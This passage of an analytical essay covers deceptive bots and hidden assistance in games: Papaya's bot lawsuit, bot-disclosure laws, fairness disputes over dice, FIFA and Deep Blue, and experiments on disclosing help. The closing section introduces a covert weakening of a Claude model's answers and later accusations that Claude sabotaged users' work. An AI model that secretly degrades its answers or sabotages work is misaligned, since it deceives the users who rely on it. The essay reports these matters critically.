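Papaya also argued that bots are so common that players expect them. Its co-founder and chief executive, Oriel Bachar, was still making a similar argument in October 2026, when he defended non-human players as a common industry tactic in an interview with the Israeli newspaper Globes and said the company had not operated in the dark (Weisberg and Shafir, 2026). If players had expected bots, though, Papaya would have had little reason to deny using them.

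Skillz commissioned two surveys on whether players believed their opponents were human and whether they cared. In the first, 400 people who had played the companies' games watched a Papaya video, and 45.8% thought the game used only human players. That rose to 60% after they read a description assembled from Papaya's own statements, though a large minority still did not think so. The survey had no control group, and Cote left the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

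The second survey asked 500 people what they would do if they learned that some supposed human opponents were bots. For comparison, it also asked about having to wait an hour for a result:

| Answer | Opponents turn out to be bots | One-hour wait for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to continue playing | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| Likely to stop playing | 66.8% | 54.8% |

Half the respondents got the "continue" question and half got the "stop" question. The wording changed the answer about bots by nearly 16 percentage points, more than the 10-to-12-point difference between the answers about bots and about waiting. The surveys therefore show that bots would drive many players away, but not exactly how many. Papaya objected that people were reacting to the news that they had been deceived, which is a fair criticism of the question. Long waits would have driven away nearly as many customers, which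 shows why the company was tempted to use bots.

### The verdict and the money

In April 2026 a jury awarded Skillz $420 million after finding that Papaya had advertised falsely. In July, Cote upheld the verdict and ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in profits. GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming* reports that this sum replaces the $420 million.

The $719 million award of profits rests on a comparison by Skillz's damages expert. At a similar stage of growth, Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to attract each paying user. The expert attributed the whole difference to bots and divided Papaya's yearly growth by 2.10 to estimate how it would have grown without them. Papaya objected that a better interface, social media and loyalty schemes could also explain its lower spending. This objection has some force, since few companies differ in only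 one respect. dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya*, an Israeli law firm's summary, notes that the jury's damages were about a third lower than the expert's $637.5 million estimate of Skillz's loss. The court took this as a sign that jurors had allowed for other causes. The award of profits includes no such reduction.

Papaya also said that if the offence was false advertising, the expert should have compared the real Papaya with one that used the same bots and told the truth about them. The court replied that no such company could have existed. It said players would not have wanted to play, and app stores and payment firms accepted the games only because Papaya presented them as contests of skill, not gambling.

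The court refused to ban Papaya from using bots, because the wrong was its false advertising. It also refused to make Papaya show its players a notice about the bots and the verdict. Papaya had stopped using bots in late 2023, and nobody had shown how many current players had seen the false claims. In *To Our Players*, a letter written after the verdict, Bachar (2026) said that "fairness and skill are at the center of our platform" and did not mention bots.

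Money won in a competitor's lawsuit goes to the competitor, so deceived customers have to bring their own cases. The law firm Perkins Coie, in its analysis *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, expects more class actions from customers who argue that undisclosed bots turned a game of skill into illegal gambling.

Skillz has not yet collected on the judgment. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, Papaya was preparing an appeal in August and maintains that the judgment contains serious legal and factual errors. Papaya also asked an Israeli court for protection from collection, but the court refused to put its first repayment plan to a vote. In October an American bankruptcy judge restricted payments from Papaya's US accounts. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that the judge found the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel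 in the months before the trial without telling the New York court. Shafir (2026) reports in Globes that, at a hearing in Tel Aviv on 17 November, the Israeli judge stressed the importance of keeping Papaya in business and told Skillz, which opposes the new plan, to offer a concrete alternative.

### Skillz's own promises and the AviaGames case

Skillz advertised "Play real people, NO BOTS, guaranteed!" and promised opponents of equal skill. Papaya countersued, alleging that both claims were false. A second ruling, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, November 2025), describes how Skillz matched players. The longer a player waited, the larger the skill gap the system allowed. Skillz also had a tool called the "Determined Outcome Matcher", which, according to an internal document, came into use when a player's "win rate is out of band". The name suggests that Skillz chose opponents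 to bring a player's results back into the normal range. Choosing human opponents this way can make a win or loss more likely without any bot.

Papaya's expert estimated that Skillz made about $37 million in extra profit from this tool between 2020 and 2024. Papaya still lost its claims because it had not shown that Skillz's statements had cost it anything. The judge did not decide whether the statements were true. Papaya also cited a Skillz guide for outside developers on how game bots should behave, but this is weak evidence that Skillz put fake customers into cash matches.

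Papaya also alleged that Skillz had created an organization to accuse its rivals of using bots (Tushnet, 2025, *game spat expands beyond false advertising to TM and (c)*). The court dismissed Papaya's claims about Skillz's statements on its competitors' games.

Skillz also accused AviaGames, another maker of cash games, of secretly matching paying customers with bots, and customers have brought their own group lawsuit over this. But the jury's February 2024 verdict in Skillz's earlier lawsuit against AviaGames was about a patent. According to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*, Skillz won $42 million because AviaGames had copied its technology, and the companies later settled for $80 million. Neither the verdict nor the settlement established that AviaGames used bots to control results, so that remains an allegation.

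### Laws on saying that one is a machine

Skillz beat Papaya under laws against false advertising and deceptive business practices, which apply to any product. Few laws deal specifically with machines that pass for people. California has had one since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone using a bot can comply by disclosing clearly and conspicuously that the account is a bot.

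Papaya's fake profiles resemble what the California law forbids because they encouraged people to pay entry fees. But a score in a results table is an unusual kind of communication, and anyone bringing a case would have to prove intent. The law probably doesn't cover bots that only shorten the queue in a free game. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot is human. It exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game.

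The European Union's rule is broader than the California law because it applies even without a sale or an intent to deceive. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, including by giving existing systems more time to label AI-generated content, but it left the date of the disclosure duty unchanged.

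A machine-learned opponent like AlphaStar, playing under an ordinary username, would seem to need a notice under Article 50, but Papaya's bots might not. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A crude fake opponent could therefore be exempt from a duty that applies to a sophisticated one, even though the player mistakes both for humans.

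Neither California's 2019 law nor the notice duty in Article 50 covers what a machine does once people know it is a machine. A studio can still give a labelled computer opponent secret income or false odds. A chatbot that introduces itself as AI meets the notice duty even if its developer has deliberately weakened some of its answers or replaced the model behind its name.

Advertising law can apply more widely, but it usually requires a false or misleading claim, so a company that promises less is harder to sue. When Papaya argued that it had no general duty to disclose its bots, the court answered that the case was about what the company had actively told people.

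## Accusations against games and programs that said they were fair

Papaya told complaining customers that it used no bots while it was using them to determine who won. Other developers have truthfully denied cheating, and many players did not believe them. Players cannot distinguish an honest denial from a false one by its wording, so they need other evidence to tell whether a program is fair.

### Puzzle Quest's lucky gems

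In Puzzle Quest, the player and a computer opponent take turns on the same board of coloured gems. A player who lines up three of a kind removes them and scores, and new gems drop into the gaps. Sometimes the three new gems match each other and score again. Johnson's Game Developer column gives the odds of this as about 2%, which is what seven equally common kinds of gem would produce (1/7 × 1/7 = 1/49).

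Over 100 refills, a player has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one lucky triple. The computer has the same odds, so the player will probably see it get one too. If each side gets 100 refills, the computer ends up with more lucky triples than the player about 40% of the time. The player cannot see the new gems until they drop, so cannot tell whether the program picked them.

According to Johnson, the developers of Puzzle Quest repeatedly promised that the game was fair, but players kept suspecting them. Fawkner, the game's creator, recalls in *AI cheating in Gems of War* that testers were already complaining before it came out. Fawkner sometimes felt cheated too, despite having written the computer opponent in two hours and knowing that it did nothing sinister.

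The team therefore had the game log every lucky drop, and built a second version that favoured the human. Testers rated the computer's luck from 1 to 9, where 5 meant equal luck. When luck was roughly equal, they gave the computer a 7. When the computer had over 20% more lucky drops than they did, they gave it a 9. They gave it a 5 only when they had about twice as many lucky drops as the computer.

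In another round, ten testers counted the lucky drops as they played. One counted accurately, and the other nine all missed some of their own. Five of them also counted too many for the computer. If testers were as likely to overcount their own luck as to undercount it, all nine would undercount only about once in 500 tries. Fawkner gave these figures from memory, so they are unreliable, but chance does not easily explain errors that all go the same way.

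Fawkner's studio answered the accusations by publishing the code that ran the opponent and the gems in two later games, Puzzle Quest 2 and Galactrix. Johnson suggested secretly reserving the lucky drops for the human. He thought the designers could then restore the balance by giving the computer stronger equipment and spells, which players would accept because the game explains them. Fawkner's ratings suggest that this would have worked, since testers thought the game was even when it favoured them two to one. The accusations of cheating were false, but this change would have made the game really cheat, in the human's favour.

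Gems of War, a later game from Fawkner's studio, similarly uses a "combo-breaker" on the Normal setting to keep lucky drops away from the computer. The studio discloses this on the same support page where it denies any bias towards the computer, so the game is more open than Johnson's version. Players who move up from Normal may still be surprised if the computer's luck suddenly improves, like the XCOM players who mistook accurate odds for rigged ones.

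### Why strong backgammon looks like lucky dice

For decades, players have also accused backgammon programs of cheating. In *Computer Dice*, a collection of forum posts, Dahl defends the dice in his program, Jellyfish. The collection also lists discussions, the oldest from 1991, of whether at least eight other programs cheat. In Backgammon Galore's *Are the Dice Rolls in Motif Fair?*, Motif's programmer says the fairness of its dice is the question he gets most often. The manual for GNU Backgammon, a free program, answers the accusation immediately after an entry titled "GNU Backgammon is too strong for me".

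A strong backgammon program seems luckier than a weak one. Rollason explains in *Backgammon Programs Cheat* that a good program arranges its pieces so that many of its next rolls will be useful and many of its opponent's will not. His company, AI Factory, makes a backgammon game, and he says that competitors with stronger programs attract even more accusations of cheating.

The effect comes from how the dice work. A player hits a lone enemy piece by landing on it, which sends it back to the start. The player can use the two dice separately or together. If the enemy piece is six points away and nothing blocks the route, 17 of the 36 possible rolls hit it: the 11 that include a six, the five that add up to six, and double two, because a double lets the player move that number up to four times. If the piece is seven points away, only the six rolls that add up to seven hit it.

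If a beginner leaves a piece exposed at a distance of six and the program leaves one at a distance of seven, ten times each, then with fair dice the program will hit about 4.7 times and the beginner about 1.7 times. To the beginner, the program seems to roll the number it needs almost three times as often.

Even when both sides play equally well, some people will see lopsided dice because so many people play. Rollason simulated 200,000 users playing ten games each. The computer received 50.02% of the 15.3 million doubles, which are valuable because they give extra moves. But 6,279 users, about 3%, saw the computer get at least 60% of the doubles. These totals give about 76 doubles per user (Rollason's article says 153), so a typical unlucky user saw the computer roll 46 doubles to their 30. About as many users saw the reverse, and presumably few of them would complain.

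Rollason also argues that AI Factory receives too few complaints to be cheating. If 1% of the unlucky users complained, the company would get about 62 complaints a day, and if it cheated every user as badly as that, it would get 2,000. This argument is weaker than the simulation because nobody knows what share of players complain. If only 0.03% did, a company that cheated everyone would also get 62 complaints a day.

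### Four ways to check the dice

Many programs count the dice rolls and show players the totals. Balanced totals rule out a program that gives itself better rolls overall, but Rollason concedes that a program could still cheat by giving itself doubles when they help and low rolls when they do no harm. He thinks such a program would be harder to write than a fair one.

One player's totals are also a small sample. Suppose a program secretly raised its own chance of a double from one in six to one in five. Rollason's figures imply about 23 rolls a side in each game, so in ten games the computer would roll about 46 doubles instead of 38. Fair dice would produce 46 or more doubles in about one of every ten such sets of games. To detect this cheat reliably, a player would have to record about 1,700 of the computer's rolls, which would take about 75 games.

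A player can also roll real dice and type in the results, which both AI Factory's game and GNU Backgammon allow. If the player rolls only after the program has moved, the program can't choose the numbers or know them in advance. A player who still loses as often has good evidence that the dice were not to blame. One reply in *random dice generator?* (2017), a thread on GNU Backgammon's mailing list, recommends this method and predicts, "You will continue losing!" The check covers only games played with real dice, so it can't directly show that the program's own dice were fair in earlier games.

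Players can use random seeds to test a program's own dice. The program generates its rolls with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. BGBlitz's *Let's talk money!* offers $1,000 to anyone who can show that the program uses unfair dice, and it invites players to type in their own seed. One of GNU Backgammon's generators adds one to the seed after each roll and lets the player see the current value, so seed 8 gives the same rolls as seed 7 without the first one.

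To check the dice, a player can play a game from seed 7, write down the rolls, then start again from seed 7 and make different moves. If the same rolls come up in the same order, the program isn't changing them to suit the position. This test can detect a double rolled at just the right moment, which counting the total number of doubles can miss. The player should choose the seed, because a program that chose its own could try thousands and keep one that favoured it. Jellyfish took its seed from the computer's clock, which gave players less control.

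Even with fair dice and a repeatable sequence, a program could still cheat by using the seed to work out the coming rolls and planning its moves around them. Motif's author says that the part of the program that chooses moves has no special access to the dice generator. Players who don't want to rely on his word can roll their own dice.

Players who suspect GNU Backgammon of cheating can read its code. Shaw (2005), in *Please convince me GNU does not cheat!*, told a doubter to download the code and have a programmer look through it. Shaw added that anyone who wanted to see real cheating could switch on the program's "Dice Manipulation" option and give either side better or worse rolls. Reading the code can reveal any kind of cheat, and users can build the program themselves from the code they have read. Few players have the skill to do this, so most have to trust those who do. AI Factory's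 business customers, whose own players made the same accusations, also went through its code in detail, but the public has only Rollason's report that they found it fair.

BGBlitz's $1,000 offer is weaker evidence than any of these checks. It gives people a reason to look for a cheat, but if nobody claims the money, it may only be because few capable people tried.

### FIFA and the patent

Players of FIFA, the football series published by Electronic Arts (EA), could not choose a seed or read the code. Many believed that EA was "scripting" matches, secretly making a team play worse to influence the result. The suspicion centred on Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a team from cards representing footballers. EA sells these cards in packs without telling buyers which footballers they will get.

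EA's own research made the suspicion more plausible. The company had patented a form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, which changes a game's difficulty during play according to how the player is doing. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that discovering the 2016 patent strengthened players' belief. EA says the technology is meant to keep players from getting bored or frustrated, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped*. In a 2017 paper, EA researchers described a system that adjusted the difficulty of successive levels to keep people playing longer. They reported that it had increased engagement by up to 9% in EA games, with a neutral effect on revenue.

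The paper and patent showed that EA could adjust difficulty and had a commercial reason to do so, but not that FIFA used the technology. Players offered videos of strange mistakes as proof, but Rock Paper Shotgun's writer found them "wildly unconvincing". A player's own results could not settle the question either. A game that matches people by skill gives them harder opponents after a run of wins, so their results will get worse with or without scripting.

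In November 2020, three players brought a class action against EA in California under the state's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. Advertising Law Updates' *Loot Boxes, Dynamic Difficulty Underpin Class-Action Complaint Against Electronic Arts* summarizes their claim that EA secretly made matches harder so that people would have to buy packs to progress. The complaint alleged that footballers performed below the abilities listed on their cards, which led people to underrate their teams and buy more packs.

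In 2017, FIFA's creative director said that matches included some random chance but that there "absolutely isn't" a system that reacts to a player's performance. EA publicly denied such claims again in 2018. During the lawsuit, it also gave the plaintiffs technical information and let them talk to its engineers. They withdrew the case on 11 February 2021, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA then said that the patented technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be", as reported in PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*.

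The withdrawal is fairly good evidence in EA's favor. The plaintiffs stood to gain from finding a hidden system, and they gave up after seeing more than any other outsider had. But no court ruled on the facts, and people drop lawsuits for many reasons, including cost. Skillz's case against Papaya shows that a lawsuit can uncover a hidden system when one exists.

Nobody seems to have measured whether belief in scripting faded after 2021, and there is little reason to expect that it did. The plaintiffs had seen technical evidence, but other players got only a third denial from EA, and the first two had not prevented the lawsuit. The third denial concerned one patented technology, so a determined sceptic could still suspect a different one, although the 2017 denial was broader.

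### Deep Blue's logs

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Kasparov came to suspect that a person had helped it in the second game. In that game, Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move instead of going after pawns, and he believed only the best human players could find such a move. At the end of the game, it mistakenly allowed him to force a draw, but he missed the chance and resigned.

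Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, give a technical explanation for both the brilliant move and the oversight. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three. Its first choice was a queen move that won material, but searching further ahead showed that this would give Kasparov good chances in return. It missed the draw because the draw was a few moves too deep for it to find.

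After the fifth game, Kasparov demanded that the arbiter seal the logs of the computer's calculations so that he could examine them after the match (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*). At the closing press conference, he called for the printouts of all six games and wanted the disputed moves tested on other machines (Seirawan, *1997 Rematch*). He also complained that IBM had resisted showing him the printouts. IBM denied any wrongdoing and promised to publish the logs in journals soon (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*).

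IBM gave Kasparov the log of the second game after the match, but his spokesman said it did not contain what they needed. The match's appeals committee found no cheating. IBM released the detailed logs only after it had retired Deep Blue. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* lists IBM's refusal of a rematch as one reason the suspicions persisted.

The argument continued in 2015 in the comments on *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015). Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, wrote that IBM had given him copies of the logs in 1997 and had seen little point in publishing them, since only conspiracy theorists cared. "Why should they have to prove a negative?" he asked. He said the logs showed that each move was the one the computer ranked first just before playing it. Another commenter replied that IBM could have edited the logs before printing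 them. There is no sign that it did, but leaving a sealed copy with the arbiter would have met this objection in advance.

Rerunning the disputed position might not have settled whether a person had intervened. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, says in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the machine might play differently if it started again from the same position, because its processors searched in parallel. A different move would therefore not have proved intervention, but if Deep Blue had chosen the bishop move in several reruns, that would have been strong evidence that it had found the move itself.

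Better chess programs eventually removed much of the suspicion that the logs had left. Silver found that in 2015 the leading programs recommended the line that Deep Blue had played. In his 2017 book, quoted by dkl in the forum thread *Deep Blue*, Kasparov wrote that ordinary programs could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves within five years, and that he owed its team an apology. The later programs refute his main reason for suspicion, the belief that no machine could have found the bishop move, though they don't prove where the move came from in 1997. *Kasparov thinks deeply about his battle with a machine* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that his honest answer to whether Deep Blue had cheated had always been "I don't know".

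### What can clear an accused program

A test can clear a program only of the particular cheat it checks for. The accuser therefore has to say how the program allegedly cheats, and the developer has to offer a check that would come out differently if the accusation were true. "The program rolls too many doubles" is easy to test, but "the game is scripted" is not, because it could refer to the opponents, the players' abilities, the referee or the ball, and ruling out one of these doesn't rule out the others.

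The best checks don't depend on the developer's honesty. Sceptics who roll the dice themselves don't have to trust anyone, as they would if they relied on a company's log being complete and unaltered. If the developer has to keep something secret during play, it can give a neutral person a sealed record beforehand, or publish a code computed from the record that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. A backgammon site could do this with its dice rolls before a match and reveal them afterwards. This would prove that the site hadn't changed the rolls during play, but not that it had chosen them fairly or kept them from its own program.

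Published code is less convincing when the program runs on a company's servers, because users can't confirm that the servers run the same code. They also can't inspect the copy of an AI model that answers them, so outsiders can't easily settle accusations such as the November 2026 claims about Claude. An independent inspector with access to the servers could check, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector, much as FIFA players had to rely on three plaintiffs and their lawyers.

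The number of complaints is a poor measure of whether a game cheats. Players accused Puzzle Quest of cheating although its gems were fair, while nobody detected NBA Jam's rule against the Bulls, according to that game's designer. A studio that wants fewer complaints may do better with Johnson's secret bonus than with proof of fairness, because Fawkner's testers felt cheated even when luck was equal.

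## Experiments on hiding and disclosing assistance

Fawkner's testers misjudged the luck in a game even while counting it, so complaints are a poor guide to whether players would accept help they knew about. Ordinary play mixes together whether a program helps a player and whether the player knows, but experiments can separate them. The fullest design tests all four combinations of help or no help, with or without an explanation.

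If help feels good because it is secret, as Scheurle's defence of secrecy implies, it should benefit people much more when they don't know about it. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the help depends on what people know. If help benefits people just as much when they know about it, a designer loses nothing by telling them.

### Help that players failed to notice

Gutwin, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) wanted people of unequal skill to enjoy shooting games together without help so obvious that it changed the game. They compared three aiming aids, and two significantly narrowed the gap in scores: area cursors, which count a near miss as a hit, and target gravity, which pulls the player's aim towards a target. *Aim Assistance in Video Games* (2026), a review, still describes such aids as a reliable way to balance a game subtly.

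A full shooter demands more than good aim. Vicencio-Moreira (2016), in *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, a thesis that Gutwin and Mandryk supervised at the University of Saskatchewan, had ten novices fight ten experts. Some rounds used an area cursor and others used "bullet magnetism", which bends a shot towards a nearby enemy. The area cursor made players more accurate, but neither aid brought the scores closer. Novices got lost on the map, while experts memorised where to find health packs and healed themselves between fights. Opinions about fairness shifted anyway:

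| Aid | Novices who called the round fair | Experts who called the round fair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Bullet magnetism | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Area cursor | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The three novices who had called the unassisted round unfair called the assisted rounds fair, although they were still losing by about as much. Three people are too few to prove anything, because if they had answered at random, all three would have said "fair" one time in eight.

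For a second study, Vicencio-Moreira made the help much stronger. The program set the help at a level from 1 to 10 by comparing the two players' scores, much as rubber-banding depends on the gap between cars. The area cursor grew by 10 pixels per level, from 90 at level 1 to 180 at level 10. Another version used bullet magnetism and kept the lowest level on for 30 seconds after the scores were equal, because novices in early trials had drawn close to experts but could not pass them. The strongest version combined bullet magnetism with changes to damage and a marker showing both players where their opponent was, even behind walls. At level 10, the weaker player could kill with two shots to the body and survive 50.

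Fifteen pairs of players with unequal skill tried each version for five minutes and also played a round without help. Every version made the scores significantly closer, and both players enjoyed the closer matches more. Weaker players considered these matches fairer, and stronger players did not consider them less fair. The people who received help barely noticed it. Their opponents noticed only the combined version, perhaps because the marker revealed it.

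These results fit Meier's remark that nobody complains about winning too much. But Vicencio-Moreira had told every pair that some rounds might include game balancing, so the players had accepted the possibility of help without knowing when it would come, much as AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to play a disguised program. This is evidence for giving general notice without the details. People who expect an ordinary match might react differently.

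### Telling both players

In a match between two people, disclosing assistance could make the weaker player feel that a win was unearned and the stronger player feel that a loss was unfair. Depping, Mandryk and colleagues (2016) studied this in *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience*, again using a multiplayer shooter. Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games*, later reviewed ten experiments on balancing contests between people and found little sign of either effect. Disclosure did not reduce enjoyment. In several of the experiments, players who knew about the help felt more competent and more absorbed, and players said they preferred openness and some control over the help.

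Gordon and colleagues also sorted 27 methods from these experiments by whether each player still played the ordinary game. Under 18, neither player did. Under eight, only the stronger player did, as when the weaker one gets secret help with aiming, and under one, only the weaker player did. No method worked like a golf handicap, which adjusts the score but not the play, and is hard to hide because it appears on the scorecard. Researchers have mostly tested help that a studio could keep secret and neglected the openly declared kind that sports have long used.

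In *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) varied help and disclosure separately. Nine people, four of them with disabilities affecting their arms or hands, played one-on-one matches in a shooter. In some matches, the program moved a player's crosshair towards the opponent, at one of three strengths depending on the player's skill. This cut the average gap in scores between disabled and non-disabled players from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Disabled players won three to five matches with help and at most one without it. Both groups rated the assisted matches as fairer and more enjoyable.

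Disclosure made no notable difference to these ratings, but nine players are too few to rule one out. If disclosure had shifted ratings by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, a study this small would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

In the interviews, seven of the nine players thought that a game should disclose the help. The disabled players saw no need to hide it. Novices without disabilities wanted to know because it would help them accept a loss, and skilled players didn't mind either way because they expected to win. People can therefore rate two matches equally and still want to know which one included help. Some of the strategy players in Gomme's thesis felt much the same way about cheating.

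Sako and colleagues also showed recordings of the matches to 29 spectators, 17 of them with disabilities. Spectators found the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable to watch. Those without disabilities judged the unassisted matches more harshly, possibly because they assumed that disabled people always need support. A public label could strengthen that assumption, and players' ratings of their own matches would not reveal this harm.

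Comparing visible help with invisible help does not isolate the effect of disclosure. *Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation (Lusty, 2026), discusses how both kinds of help affect players of a 3D platform game, with coyote time and visual guidance among its examples. These two differ in more than visibility, because visual guidance also shows players where to go. A player who disliked it might object to being directed rather than to knowing that the game was helping. A cleaner test of disclosure would give all players coyote time and explain it to half of them.

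### An adaptive AI that did not exist

Even false information about a game can change how people experience it. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) had 21 people play Don't Starve, a survival game with randomly generated maps, in two 20-minute sessions. They told the players that in one session an "adaptive AI" would adjust the game world to their performance, but both sessions used the same ordinary game.

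After each session, players filled in a questionnaire about immersion, the feeling of being so involved in a game that one loses track of time and surroundings. Scores can range from 31 to 155. Players averaged 119.9 for the session with the imaginary AI and 111.9 for the other.

Players credited the AI with things that had happened by chance. One thought it supplied resources as they were needed, and another thought it moved plentiful materials further away. Eleven found the "adaptive" session harder than the other, ten found it easier, and none found them equal. All of them were surprised to learn the truth. Bungie's testers had similarly mistaken Halo's tougher enemies for more intelligent ones, though those enemies' health really had changed.

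People who compare two sessions may look for differences, so Denisova and Cairns repeated the experiment with 40 new players who each played only once. The half who had heard about the AI averaged 124.2 for immersion, against 116.0 for the rest. They were also much more likely to agree that the game changed when they were doing too well or too badly.

This second experiment does not show that the false description made the game more fun. According to the paper's text, the informed players enjoyed the game more, but the averages it reports are lower for them (4.25 out of 5) than for the others (4.60). The difference was not statistically significant. Part of the rise in immersion may have come from players thinking harder to try to work out what the AI was doing.

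In the first experiment, the imaginary AI had a much larger effect on players who had never heard of adaptive AI, though only five players were in that group.

### When the adaptation was real

A description of real help might work differently, because players could look for the help and be disappointed, or find it unfair. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, tested this with 120 people, who had 90 seconds to shoot as many zombie toys as they could. For half of them, the clock ran slower when they were doing badly and faster when they were doing well, by amounts too small to notice. Within each half, a third of the players were told nothing about the clock, a third were told that it adapted to them, and a third were told exactly how.

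Players who got the full explanation felt significantly more immersed than those who were told nothing, although the researchers had expected the explanation to spoil the effect, perhaps by making the clock seem unfair. Players who were told only that the clock adapted did not differ significantly from either group. The adaptive clock also raised immersion, by about the same amount whether or not players knew about it. There was no sign of the interaction that would appear if the help depended on secrecy.

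The adaptive clock accounted for about 16% of the variation in immersion that the other factors did not explain, and what players were told about it accounted for about 8%. What they were told also affected their scores. Players told nothing averaged 336 points, those told only that the clock adapted averaged 408, and those given the full explanation averaged 384. Some players tried to use the rule to gain extra time, but this can't fully explain the differences, since the players who were told only that the clock adapted scored highest.

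In a second experiment, 60 people played a Halloween game for 20 minutes. The adaptive version changed the player's health and strength, and the distance at which monsters noticed the player, based on how much candy the player had collected and how often the character had died. Actually adapting the game and telling players about adaptation each raised immersion by a similar amount. Both effects were still present at the end, although the researchers had expected the effect of telling players to fade.

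With only 15 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction. An interaction did appear for one of the five components of immersion, the feeling of being cut off from the real world. But if the components are independent, testing each one separately will produce at least one such result by chance more than a fifth of the time.

These findings weaken the argument that help must stay hidden to work, at least for single-player games. Even strong players did not seem to resent a clock that ran faster for them. But they had no rival to compare themselves with, and participants in the second experiment had reservations about adaptation in multiplayer games.

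Players who were told about a nonexistent adaptation also became more immersed, which gives studios a reason to make false claims. Hi Octane's vehicle statistics relied on the same effect. Denisova and Cairns recommend that developers describe such features truthfully. They also warn that anyone who tests a new version of a game probably expects an improvement, which may be enough to produce one. For the same reason, early praise for an advertised AI, such as Forza Motorsport's, is weaker evidence of its quality.

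Goncalves et al. (2026) studied whether people do better on tests of visual attention after playing an action game because they expect to improve. People who had been given a reason to expect a benefit performed no differently from people who had not. But the attempt to raise expectations had failed, so this comparison can't show how higher expectations would have affected performance. It does show that an experimenter's suggestion may not be enough to change what people believe.

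### Who gets the credit for help

Players who don't know they are being helped may also overrate their own skill, as XCOM's players seem to have done on the Normal setting. *Harder Than You Think* examined this problem outside games, in eight experiments with 2,440 people recruited online. Participants had outside help with tasks such as recalling facts. They judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay, or when they had to choose to use it.

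This suggests that designers can make help noticeable without explaining it. Delaying help gives people time to find out what they can do alone, and letting them choose it reminds them that they needed something extra. The forum poster who wanted XCOM to give players a few points to spend on important rolls was proposing help that players choose. Players who spend a point to turn a miss into a hit know why they hit. They wouldn't know this if the game gave them a secret bonus, and they may forget about a bonus even if they have read about it in a menu.

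Overconfidence is a separate problem from slower learning. Gordon and colleagues report that longer-term studies contradict the idea that assistance stops players from improving. Players may therefore get better at a game while overestimating how much of their success is their own.

### Notice before play and exposure afterwards

The experiments seem to conflict with what designers have seen. Wawro described players who were shocked by Scheurle's collection of tricks, and Skillz's survey suggested that many players would leave if they discovered bots. In the laboratory, disclosure did little harm and sometimes improved the game.

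The timing of disclosure accounts for much of the conflict. Denisova and Cairns explained the adaptation before play, so their players could take it into account from the start. Scheurle's readers learned about the tricks after years of play, when they may already have been proud of narrow escapes that the tricks had made possible. Skillz's survey also differed because it concerned games played for money and asked people to imagine that a company had misled them. A studio can't infer from the laboratory results that players will be just as calm if they discover the help for themselves.

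Short sessions also leave players little time to exploit a rule. Some players in the zombie game tried to get extra time within a single 90-second round. Over weeks, they might learn to play badly on purpose at the right moment, as Mario Kart drivers hang back to get better items. A rule that works well when players first hear about it could then spoil the game, even if nobody thinks it is unfair.

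The stakes were also low. Vicencio-Moreira paid each participant $10 regardless of who won, and nobody had a ranking to protect. A faster clock also gives a strong player a harder game, which the player may want. Someone who uses an AI assistant for work normally wants its best answer and gains nothing from a secretly weakened one. Calm reactions to an adaptive clock are therefore poor evidence of how people would react to covert degradation.

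These researchers also did not measure whether people kept trusting whoever had described the game to them. Denisova and Cairns came closest in 2015, when they told players that the adaptive AI had never existed. They recorded the players' surprise but did not test whether those players would believe the next description they heard. A researcher could test this by giving deceived players another game with a real adaptive AI, describing it accurately, and comparing their reactions with those of people who had never been deceived.

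## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits on AI research

Denisova and Cairns left open whether people who have been misled once believe the next thing they are told. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this question by accident in 2026. In June it began weakening some of a new model's answers without telling the users who received them, but it apologized and stopped within about two days. In November, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, many of them did not believe Anthropic's denial.

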